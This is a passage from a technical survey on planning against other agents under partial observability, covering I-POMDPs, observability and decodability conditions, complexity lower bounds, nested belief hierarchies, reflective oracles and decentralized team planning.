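If $i$ has a list of policies and a good response to each, it may only need to recognise which policy $j$ is using. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* tests this idea in a pursuit game on a 25-by-25 grid. One pursuer flies above the buildings with a wide view, and another on the ground tries to catch an evader. The evader follows one of nine policies, and the pursuers have a response trained against each. At every step, a selector chooses which response to follow.

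Two of the selectors were classifiers that predicted the evader's policy and used the matching response. A third was trained with reinforcement learning to choose whichever response led to the most reward. Its return was 11.2% higher than the better classifier's and 19.8% higher than the other's.

The best response to another agent's most likely policy can be a bad choice under uncertainty. Suppose the other agent follows one of three policies, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A response specialised to the first might earn 10 against it and −10 against the others, for an expected reward of −2. A cautious response that earns 5 against all three is much better, although it isn't the best response to any of them.

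The other reason is that each response learned to play from the start of the game. After a few switches, the pursuers may be in positions that were rare in the matching response's training. To test this, the experimenters revealed the evader's true policy partway through the game and used the matching response from then on. The later they did this, the worse the pursuers performed. If they did it late enough, the pursuers performed worse than with the reward-trained selector, which never received this information. Late in the game, that selector chose the matching response no more often than chance.

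Like learned encoders, this method does most of its computation before play. Building both sides' policies took 17 training runs of 20 million steps each. Training the selector itself then took 60% fewer steps than training a policy directly on the pursuers' basic actions, and the selector performed about as well.

### When the true policy is missing from the list

In both sets of experiments, $j$'s policy was always on the list. Schwartz and Kurniawati leave unlisted policies for future work, and in the pursuit game the evader always used one of the nine known policies.

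Bayes' rule gives no probability to a policy that $i$ has left out of its prior, so $i$ can become very confident in a wrong one. Suppose $i$ thinks that the driver $j$ gives way either 90% or 30% of the time, and initially considers both equally likely, but $j$ actually gives way 60% of the time. After 100 encounters in which $j$ gave way 60 times, the odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of the 30% policy. That is half the true rate, and more data will usually make $i$ more certain of it.

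One precaution is to add the no-information model, which gives both actions probability 0.5. After the same 100 encounters, the odds favour it over the 30% policy by about 29 million to 1, and its prediction is much closer to the truth. It adds only one dimension to the belief. However, it doesn't predict $j$ in detail, so $i$ can't exploit any pattern in $j$'s behaviour.

### Observations that separate beliefs

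The second way to make planning easier doesn't limit the number of hidden states directly. Golowich and colleagues assume that if two beliefs are far apart, they also lead the agent to expect clearly different observations. Let $O(o \mid s)$ be the probability of observing $o$ in hidden state $s$, and let $\Pr(o \mid b)$ be its average under belief $b$. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

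$$\sum_o \bigl|\Pr(o \mid b) - \Pr(o \mid b')\bigr| \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_s \bigl|b(s) - b'(s)\bigr|$$

Suppose an agent hears a growl on every turn, and the growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If the agent believes that the tiger is on the left with probability $p$, it expects a growl from the left with probability $0.15 + 0.7p$. The difference between the observations that two beliefs predict is therefore 0.7 times the difference between the beliefs, so $\gamma = 0.7$. In the inspector example, $\gamma = 0$ because the observations never depend on which clause the inspector chose. The condition doesn't restrict how actions change the state. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage because a designer can often add better sensors but can't change the laws that govern the system.

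If observations are informative, old evidence gradually stops mattering. Suppose one agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and another has lost its records and restarts from 0.5. After both hear two growls from the left, their beliefs are 0.995 and 0.970, so the gap has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.025. An unexpected observation can widen the gap. If the beliefs are 0.97 and 0.5, a growl from the right changes them to 0.85 and 0.15. But Golowich and colleagues prove that, on average, the gap shrinks exponentially fast in any observable POMDP.

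Their planner therefore keeps only the last $L$ actions and observations, and computes an approximate belief by assuming that all states were equally likely before then. It stores one value for each possible recent history and works backwards from the final step. To get within $\epsilon$ of the optimal expected reward, it needs time

$$H\,\bigl(|A|\,|\Omega|\bigr)^{C\log(|S|H/\epsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

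where $H$ is the horizon, $|\Omega|$ is the number of observations and $C$ is a constant. For a fixed $\gamma$, this is quasipolynomial. The exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, whereas listing all the histories gives an exponent of $H$.

The result describes how the time grows, but its constants are too large for practical use. In the 85% growl example, the better of the two proofs guarantees an average gap below 0.01 only if the agent remembers more than a million turns. A direct calculation shows that 14 turns are enough if the tiger stays put.

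Golowich and colleagues show that planning can remain hard when every pair of hidden *states* can be distinguished by observation but some pairs of beliefs cannot. Suppose $j$ is a polite, neutral or rude driver, and flashes its headlights on each turn with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 respectively. Any two of these types are easy to tell apart over time. But $i$ expects a flash with probability 0.5 both if it is certain that $j$ is neutral and if it thinks $j$ is equally likely to be polite or rude. These two beliefs predict the same observation, so $\gamma = 0$.

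### Observations that allow a guess

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace observability with a weaker condition. A decoder guesses the hidden state from the latest observation alone, possibly using randomness. The POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if, at every step, some decoder is correct with probability at least $\rho$ whatever the true state. In the growl example, guessing the side of the growl gives $\rho = 0.85$.

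The three types of driver satisfy this condition too. After a flash, the decoder outputs "polite" with probability 0.53 and "neutral" otherwise. After no flash, it outputs "rude" with probability 0.53 and "neutral" otherwise. It is right about 47% of the time for each type, although $\gamma$ is 0. Dobson and colleagues prove that every $\gamma$-observable POMDP is also decodable, with $\rho$ at least a constant times $\gamma^2$. They also show that a linear program finds the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

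Their planner doesn't depend on old evidence losing its importance. If the decoder had just guessed correctly and the agent knew it, the agent could forget everything that happened earlier. It never knows this for certain, but a run of wrong guesses becomes very unlikely over time. The proof treats each step as an exact revelation of the state with probability $\rho/2$, without telling the agent which steps these are. The planner stores the last $L$ steps and a probability for each possible time of the latest revelation. These probabilities summarise the older evidence, and the planner rounds them to a grid. The window has length

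$$L = \frac{2}{\rho}\ln\frac{4H^2}{\epsilon}$$

rounded up, or $H$ if that is smaller. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is at most

$$\left(\frac{C_1|A|\,|\Omega|\,|S|\,H}{\epsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\epsilon)/\rho}$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. This is also quasipolynomial for a fixed $\rho$.

In a 100-turn game with the same growls, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1 on each turn, the planner needs a window of 25 turns to come within 1 of the best possible total reward. That is far shorter than a million turns, but the bound on the number of recent histories is still $12^{25}$, or about $10^{27}$. Neither result gives a planner that anyone could run on a game of this length.

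### Do models of another agent meet these conditions?

In an I-POMDP, every additional model of $j$ adds hidden states. Observability requires at least as many observations as hidden states, because with fewer there are always two different beliefs that predict the same observations, as with the three drivers and two signals.

Decodability has no such cutoff, but it gets weaker as the number of states grows. The decoder is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. If $D(s \mid o)$ is the probability that it guesses $s$ after observation $o$, adding up over all the states gives

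$$\rho\,|S| \;\le\; \sum_s\sum_o O(o \mid s)\,D(s \mid o) \;\le\; \sum_o\sum_s D(s \mid o) = |\Omega|$$

because no $O(o \mid s)$ exceeds 1 and the guesses after each observation have total probability 1. So $\rho$ is at most $|\Omega|/|S|$, where $S$ now stands for the full set of interactive states.

In the earlier example with 10 physical states, 1,000 models of $j$ and 5 observations, $\rho$ is at most $5/10{,}000 = 0.0005$. For a 100-turn game with the same accuracy as above, the formula gives a window of about 42,000 turns. The planner would have to remember the whole game, so the theorem would not reduce the computation compared with listing every history. For the window to be shorter than the game, $\rho$ must be above 0.21, which allows fewer than five interactive states per observation.

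Better sensors help only to a limited extent. If $i$ could see the physical state perfectly and which of four actions $j$ took, it would have 40 possible observations, and the limit on $\rho$ would rise to $40/10{,}000 = 0.004$, which is $|A_j|/|M_j|$. Once $i$ sees the physical state, $\rho$ depends on how much $i$ can learn from a single action about which of the 1,000 models is right.

The count can even be too optimistic. If the state has to record $j$'s last action, as with creaking doors, then model non-observability means that $i$ cannot at that moment distinguish between models that could have led to the same action. If two models can lead to the same action in the same physical state, $\gamma$ is 0, and if $n$ can, $\rho$ is at most $1/n$.

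These conditions fail because they apply to each observation separately, whereas people usually reveal their intentions over several actions. A neutral driver flashes twice in a row with probability 0.25, but if the driver is equally likely to be polite or rude, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$. Two turns can therefore distinguish beliefs that one turn can't. A condition on several observations together would be a more natural assumption for modelling other agents, but Golowich and colleagues leave open whether it would also make planning easier.

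### The lower bound and the refuted hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasipolynomial time is close to the best possible for observable POMDPs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula with at most three variables per clause. ETH states that for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{cn}$, ignoring polynomial factors.

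OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the new algorithms take time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. To find out whether observable POMDPs might now have a polynomial-time planner, we need to look at how the original proof used ETH.

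The proof turns a formula into a POMDP whose sensor shows the complete hidden state with probability $\gamma$ and a random state otherwise. In each of many rounds, the environment secretly picks a clause, and the agent sets the $n$ variables in blocks of $\sqrt{\gamma n}$, which takes $\sqrt{n/\gamma}$ turns. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its assignments satisfied the chosen clause in every round.

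If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent can use it in every round and always get the reward. If no assignment does, the agent has to learn the clause from the sensor while it can still adapt its assignment. With probability at least $e^{-2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$, the sensor reveals nothing during a round. When this happens, the agent fails with probability at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. Over $2n^3e^{2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$ rounds, it is likely to fail at least once, so its expected reward is at most 0.5. A planner that computes the optimal value to within 0.1 can distinguish a value of at most 0.5 from a value of 1, and so solves 3-SAT.

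The resulting POMDP is large. Its size $K$, the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, is about $n^7e^{2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$. A planner that ran in time $K^c$ for some constant $c$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ when $\gamma$ is fixed.

The new algorithms are much slower than that. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, their exponent is about 700,000, while $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000. A polynomial-time planner would still be a much greater breakthrough for 3-SAT than the refutation of ETH. The new algorithms also don't provide a faster planner, because the proof translates formulas into planning problems, not the reverse.

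They have no practical effect on solving formulas either. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. They also showed that one form of OpenAI's method needs at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$, on typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. Refining that form could at best achieve the kind of speed that a polynomial-time planner would imply.

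The lower bound now needs a different assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which they prove is equivalent to the statement that, for every fixed $\epsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $O(2^{n^{1-\epsilon}})$. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, but an algorithm with an exponent proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ would. Under SH, observable POMDPs still have no polynomial-time planner.

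Most of the stronger claim also holds under SH. For a fixed $\gamma$, SH rules out a planner that takes time $K^{(\log K)^{0.99}}$, since such a planner would solve 3-SAT with an exponent of about $n^{0.995}$. But SH doesn't rule out a planner that takes time $K^{\log K/\log\log K}$, whereas ETH does. Brunner and colleagues describe the same small loss for many other problems.

The standard conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] also rules out a polynomial-time planner. It says that no algorithm can find $k$ mutually connected nodes in a network of $N$ nodes in time $F(k)\,N^c$, with a computable function $F$ and a fixed $c$. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, lists as a known consequence that no algorithm decides formulas with clauses of any length in $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ time multiplied by a polynomial in the formula's length. The construction of Golowich and colleagues also works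 for such formulas if the number of rounds grows with $m$ instead of $n^3$, so a polynomial-time planner would decide them within that time.

Dobson and colleagues apply the same lower bound to decodable POMDPs, since every observable POMDP is also decodable. Their statement of the bound assumes ETH, so it needs the same correction.

Most of the hardness results for POMDPs never used ETH. The table shows what each one assumes.

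| Result | Assumption needed | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time planner for general POMDPs, even with a constant error | P ≠ PSPACE | None |
| Near-optimal policies for general POMDPs may have no short description | The exponential hierarchy doesn't collapse | None |
| No algorithm decides whether a policy reaches a target reward over an unlimited horizon | None | None |
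| No polynomial-time planner with high accuracy when only pairs of states are distinguishable | P ≠ NP | None, although the original proof used ETH to rule out some exponential running times too |
| No polynomial-time planner for observable or decodable POMDPs | SH or FPT ≠ W[1], instead of ETH | Needs a new assumption |

The fourth row follows from Golowich and colleagues' construction for distinguishable pairs. The construction turns a formula into a polynomial-size POMDP, so a fast planner with an error below $1/m$ would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The inspector example depends only on the first row, so planning against a long list of possible intentions is as hard as it was before October 2026.

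## Agents that model each other

The inspector chose its clause before play began, so nothing $i$ did could change its intention. Other agents often choose their actions based on what they expect $i$ to do. Suppose $j$ has one turn left in the tiger game and has heard two growls from the left. If $i$ opened a door between the two growls, the first one is worthless. Ignoring creaks, $j$ should listen if it thinks the probability of that is above about 68%, and otherwise open the right-hand door.

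To predict $j$, $i$ has to know what $j$ believes about $i$. But $j$'s prediction of $i$ depends on what $j$ thinks $i$ believes about $j$, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think.

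### A finite hierarchy

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end the regress by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on. Subintentional models can appear at any level because they contain no beliefs that need modelling.

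The planner also starts at the lowest level and works up. It solves the level-0 POMDPs to get the probabilities of the level-0 agents' actions. Given those probabilities, each level-1 problem is also a POMDP, and its solution gives the action probabilities needed at level 2.

Suppose each agent considers $M$ models of the other. A level-3 agent $i$ then has $M$ level-2 models of $j$. Each of those contains $M$ level-1 models of $i$, and each of these contains $M$ level-0 models of $j$. The number of POMDPs to solve is

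$$1 + M + M^2 + \cdots + M^l = O(M^l)$$

for level $l$. With $M = 10$ and $l = 3$ the total is 1,111, and two more levels raise it to 111,111.

This count assumes that each model of $j$ contains a different set of models of $i$. If all the models at one level share the same ten models at the level below, the planner can solve each model once and store the result. A level-3 agent then needs only 31 solutions.

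Nesting multiplies the time a planner needs but doesn't greatly increase the memory. The planner can work out $j$'s action when needed, erase the working and repeat the calculation later, so each level adds only a polynomial amount of memory. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that finitely nested planning is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, and usually PSPACE-complete. Over an unlimited horizon it is undecidable, as POMDP planning is.

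### When belief updates create new models

In the formula $O(M^l)$, $M$ is fixed, but an intentional model usually turns into several new ones whenever $j$ receives an observation. In the tiger game with creaks, the number of models can grow sixfold per turn, so ten initial models may become 2,160 after three turns. With 2,160 models at each level, $M^3$ is about 10 billion, compared with 1,000 for ten models.

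Hoang and Low measured this growth in a game with 10 physical states, 3 actions and 8 observations. They used I-PBVI, the point-based planner that keeps every belief that agent $j$ could reach from a few starting points. Planning two steps ahead required 66,110 interactive states. Planning three steps ahead required 1,587,010, and the program ran out of memory after ten hours. The increase is about 24-fold, which is the number of possible action-observation pairs.

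One set of alpha vectors covers all the beliefs of an agent with a given frame, so the new models make each problem larger but do not increase the number of problems. $M$ stays bounded only if updating a model always produces another model already in the set, as with finite-state controllers, or if the planner merges or discards models as it goes.

### Choosing a level

A higher level doesn't always give a better prediction. In matching pennies, players $i$ and $j$ each show one side of a coin. Player $i$ wins if the sides match, and $j$ wins if they differ. Suppose the level-0 model of $j$ shows heads 60% of the time out of habit. A level-1 $i$ then shows heads. A level-2 $j$ expects this and shows tails, so a level-3 $i$ shows tails, and a level-4 $j$ goes back to heads. The choices repeat every four levels and never settle on one side.

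A level-1 $i$ therefore loses every round against a level-2 $j$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that a finitely nested agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Agent $i$ gets some protection if it spreads its belief over several possible levels for $j$ and updates on what $j$ does, but only against opponents at levels below its own.

### Infinite nesting

With no lowest level, there is no POMDP to solve first. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe belief updates and optimal actions as then only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the exact answer but never reach it.

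Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of approximation. A quantity is estimable if a program can compute it to any desired accuracy, as it can with $\pi$. A quantity is limit-computable if some program's outputs converge to it, even if we may never know how close they are. An agent that has to act at a fixed time can rely on an estimable prediction. If the prediction is only limit-computable, the agent can use the program's latest output, but that output might still be far off.

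Adding levels doesn't guarantee that the answers even converge. In matching pennies, the best action keeps switching between heads and tails as the depth increases.

### Why two equal agents cannot both be right

Agents that model each other can run into difficulties even with unlimited computing time. Suppose both players in matching pennies are deterministic programs, and each correctly predicts the other and plays its best reply. Then $i$ shows the same side as $j$, while $j$ shows the opposite side to $i$, which is impossible. If each program predicts by simulating the other, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another simulation.

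Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi credit Ken Binmore with pointing out in 1990 that a computable agent may be suboptimal when it plays against others. They compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also come from self-reference. Nachbar and Zame (1996) make the point precise in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proving that in many repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

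A simpler game shows how this can happen even if $i$ knows $j$'s strategy exactly. On turn $n$, $i$ bets on whether computer program number $n$ will output "red" or "blue". Each turn, $j$ runs all the programs a little further. When one of them outputs a colour, $j$ gives $i$ a bonus if the bet on that program was right. If a program never outputs a colour, the bet on it has no effect. Player $j$'s strategy is computable because $j$ only runs programs and compares colours.

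A best response would win every bet that can be won. But for any computable strategy $i$ uses, some program on the list simulates $i$ up to that program's own turn and then outputs the colour $i$ didn't choose. Player $i$ loses this bet but would have won it with the other colour, so its strategy is not a best response.

This rules out exact best responses, but discounting makes the limit less serious, as it does for undecidable POMDPs. If $i$ knows $j$'s program, it can come within any chosen amount of the best possible total discounted reward.

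The larger problem is deciding which policies each agent should consider possible. If $i$ considers every computable policy of $j$, then $i$'s own best response may not be computable. In that case, if $j$ also considers only computable policies, its prior assigns zero probability to $i$'s actual policy, and updating by Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

### Giving the truth some weight

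A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies infinitely repeated games in which the players see each other's actions, know their own payoffs and best-respond to their beliefs. It shows that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

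The condition allows a probability as small as one in a billion, but it is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players might get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed turn, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever.

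If $i$ believes that $j$ uses one of these strategies, $i$ expects $j to defect forever after any defection, so $i$ should then do the same. Before any defection, $i$ only has to decide when to defect first. Its best response is therefore in the same set, and both players can have correct beliefs.

This no longer holds if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. After a defection, $i$ may gain by cooperating again, because $j$ may be playing tit-for-tat and would then return to cooperation. No strategy in the set does this, so $i$'s best response may lie outside the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

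Two other papers show how hard the condition is to meet. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) identifies an obstacle to deriving it from cautious beliefs alone, meaning beliefs that leave many strategies open. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes simple games in which rational players who are unsure of some facts about the game almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

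Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi take Kalai and Lehrer's result to suggest that I-POMDP agents could become approximately optimal, but they leave open whether the result applies to I-POMDPs. In an I-POMDP, agent $i$ may not see what agent $j$ does, and the physical state changes as they play.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a much larger set of policies that does contain a grain of truth. They give every agent access to the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $T$ may also query the oracle, even about $T$ itself.

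The oracle must answer yes if the probability that a program outputs 1 is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 0.5 and either answer is allowed.

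An agent can use this to choose between two actions. Suppose it can describe a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward from each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether this probability is above 0.5, and shows heads if the answer is yes. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise. In a single round of matching pennies between players who know each other's programs, the only consistent answers make each player show heads half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium that no pair of deterministic programs could reach.

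The set of all policies that a program can compute with the oracle's help includes every computable policy and the best responses to suitable priors over the set itself. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that each agent's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth even when the environment includes other Bayesian agents of equal power.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one of these oracles is limit-computable. At step $k$, their algorithm proposes answers to the first $k$ questions, as probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program for at most $k$ steps to check the answers, and changes earlier ones if it finds a contradiction. The answers converge, but nobody can tell from the output how close they are to their limits. By step 10, there are already about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers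 to search.

A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which $i$ repeats heads, heads, tails forever and $j$ always shows heads. Player $i$ wins two thirds of the rounds and $j$ wins one third, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Each player's prior makes it very likely that any deviation will reduce its rewards to zero forever, so both are Bayes-optimal and neither ever tests this belief.

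Their remedy is Thompson sampling: an agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. This produces enough exploration for the agents to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. Wyeth and colleagues later completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original case, which they say the 2016 paper had not fully proved. Ordinary Bayesian players who know the repeated game and share an oracle also converge, without added exploration.

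The shared oracle is a strong assumption. More than one set of predictions can be consistent, and sharing an oracle gives every agent the same set. Agents with different oracles might disagree about what each of them will do.

### Agents that also predict themselves

In an I-POMDP, $i$ predicts $j$ but treats its own next action as a free choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded Bayesian agents, which also predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains the agent, the other agents and their surroundings. Agent $i$'s own action can then be evidence about what $j$ will do, for example if both run copies of the same AI model.

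This can change the best action. Suppose $i$ plays the prisoner's dilemma above once against a similar agent $j$, and believes that $j$ will make the same choice as $i$ with probability $q$, whichever choice $i$ makes. Cooperating has an expected reward of $3q$, and defecting has an expected reward of $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above $5/7$ (about 0.71). If $i$ treats $j$'s action as independent of its own choice, defecting is always better, because it earns more whatever $j$ does.

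Whether $i$ should reason this way is disputed. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that $i$ takes it, even if the action is only evidence of that outcome. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, and $i$'s choice doesn't cause $j$'s. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict.

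The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues still assumes a grain of truth, now in the agents' beliefs about the whole universe. Under that assumption, the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response given its own beliefs. To show that the assumption can hold for a very broad set of hypotheses, they also construct a universal agent that considers every computable universe. This construction uses reflective oracles, so it is an ideal to approximate rather than a practical algorithm.

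| Result | Main assumptions | Long-run outcome | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer | Repeated game, visible actions, a grain of truth | Accurate predictions and nearly Nash play | For some small sets of strategies |
| Leike and colleagues | Shared reflective oracle, Thompson sampling | Nearly Nash play, even in an unknown game | Only in the limit |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Shared reflective oracle, known repeated game | Nearly Nash play by Bayesian players | Only in the limit |
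| Meulemans and colleagues | A grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent | Nearly a subjective embedded equilibrium | Not in the universal version |

None of these results limits how long learning takes in a way that would help an agent with a fixed number of turns.

### Planning for a whole team

If the agents share one reward, a planner could choose all their policies together before play begins. This would avoid the regress, because the planner would not need to model what $j$ believes about $i$. The standard model for this is the decentralized POMDP, in which each agent acts on its own observations.

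But the search is harder than planning for $i$ alone. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve it, even if P = PSPACE. The problem is equally hard when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state, so the difficulty comes from how information is divided between the agents.

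The proof starts from the puzzle of covering a square board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. The input gives the board's side length in binary, so twenty digits can describe a board about a million squares wide, with about a trillion squares in total. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

In the corresponding team problem, each agent sees a random square of the board and names a tile for it, without communicating with the other agent. If they see the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, they must name compatible tiles. They avoid any risk of a penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole board.

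The environment stores only one bit of each square's location, because storing both locations in full would require exponentially many states. It later has the agents repeat their locations bit by bit. The agents don't know which bit will be checked, so an agent that gives a different location risks contradicting the stored bit. As the agents repeat the bits, the environment needs only a little memory to determine whether the squares are the same or adjacent.

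Now suppose $j$'s tiling is fixed and follows a simple rule, such as a chessboard pattern. Agent $i$ can choose a tile for each square separately, to fit $j$'s tiles there and next to it. Finding a best response to a fixed policy is easier in general for the same reason. Agent $i$'s choice after one history doesn't restrict its choice after another, so a planner can work branch by branch, as in any POMDP.

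When a planner must choose both agents' policies, its choices constrain one another. Agent $j$ must act the same way whenever it has seen the same observations, even if $i$ has seen something different. A planner that explores one branch must therefore store its choice for $j$ there, because the same choice applies on many other branches. The obvious method, writing down both policies in full and then evaluating them, takes exponential space.

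The easier problem, nested modelling, also has a less ambitious goal, which is to find each agent's best response to its model of the other rather than the best joint plan. Suppose both agents get 10 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the level-0 model of $j$ chooses B 95% of the time, a level-1 $i$ expects 0.95 from B and 0.5 from A, so it chooses B. A level-2 $j$ then chooses B too, as do agents at every higher level. A team planner would have found the joint plan worth 10.

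### Letting the other agent see everything

Hoang and Low make nesting cheap by assuming that both agents see the physical state. In their nested MDP, a level-0 agent expects the other to act at random. An agent at level $k$ expects the other to reason at one of the levels from 0 to $k-1$, and gives each level a probability. There are no hidden beliefs to track and there is only one model of each agent at each level, so a level-3 agent has to solve six MDPs, including its own, instead of 1,111 POMDPs. The total time is

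$$O(kh|S|^2)$$

for a horizon of $h$, if the number of actions is fixed. It grows in proportion to the level instead of exponentially.

In a test on a simulated road junction with more than 18,000 states, an autonomous car had to cross the path of a car driven by a script that stood in for a human. Across 800 crossings, planning at levels 1 and 2 gave a lower combined penalty for delays and accidents than planning at level 0. However, the script expected the autonomous car to act at random, which is close to what a level-1 planner assumes, so the test provides little evidence about real drivers.

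I-POMDP Lite extends the idea to cases where $i$ can't see the whole state. It assumes that $j$ sees the whole state and follows its nested-MDP policy. Since $j$'s action then depends only on the physical state, $i$ needs a belief only over $S$. With point-based planning at a set $B$ of beliefs, the total time is $O(h|S|(k|S| + |B|^2))$.

Hoang and Low compared it with I-PBVI in the game with 10 physical states and 8 observations. Both planners faced one opponent that saw only noisy signals and another that saw everything.

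| Planner | Steps planned ahead | Reward against the opponent with noisy signals | Reward against the opponent that saw everything | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-PBVI | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 s |
| I-PBVI | 3 | Out of memory | Out of memory | – |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 17.40 | 24.23 | 0.45 s |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 s |

I-PBVI lost heavily to the second opponent because none of its models of $j$ saw everything. The first opponent matched I-PBVI's assumptions exactly, yet I-POMDP Lite still scored higher. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to its planning further ahead. But I-POMDP Lite scored 15.22 when it planned only one step ahead, so longer plans may not fully explain the difference, although the margins of error for that score and I-PBVI's overlap. In a game with 100 states, I-POMDP Lite took about six and a half hours to plan 100 steps ahead, while I-PBVI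 couldn't plan two steps ahead in 12 hours.

The simplification works best when $j$'s sensors are good. It fails in the tiger game, because a $j$ that could see the tiger would open the prize door on every turn. If $i$ expects that and can't see what $j$ does, it assumes that the game randomly repositions the tiger before every growl. It never becomes more than 85% sure where the tiger is, so it never opens a door, even if the real $j$ just keeps listening. In general, I-POMDP Lite can't predict an agent that acts to gather information.

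Hoang and Low also prove that the loss of reward is at most proportional to the largest error in the predicted probabilities of $j$'s actions. With 3 actions, 8 observations and a discount factor of 0.95, the long-run bound is about 55,000 times the product of that error and the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if the error is below about 0.04%.

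### Learning nested beliefs from samples

Another approach keeps the nested beliefs but trains neural networks to approximate them. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) represents a belief about the physical state by $K$ sampled states, a belief about $j$'s belief by $K$ such collections, and so on. A network with memory takes $i$'s observations as input and learns to generate these nested samples, and $i$'s policy uses the network's internal representation as an extra input.

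The number of samples matters because a single one can't show how certain $j$ is. Moreno and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of the tiger game. Each time the first player listens, there is a 50% chance of a growl, which tells it exactly where the tiger is. The second player hears any growl but not where it came from, and has to guess whether the first player will now open a door.

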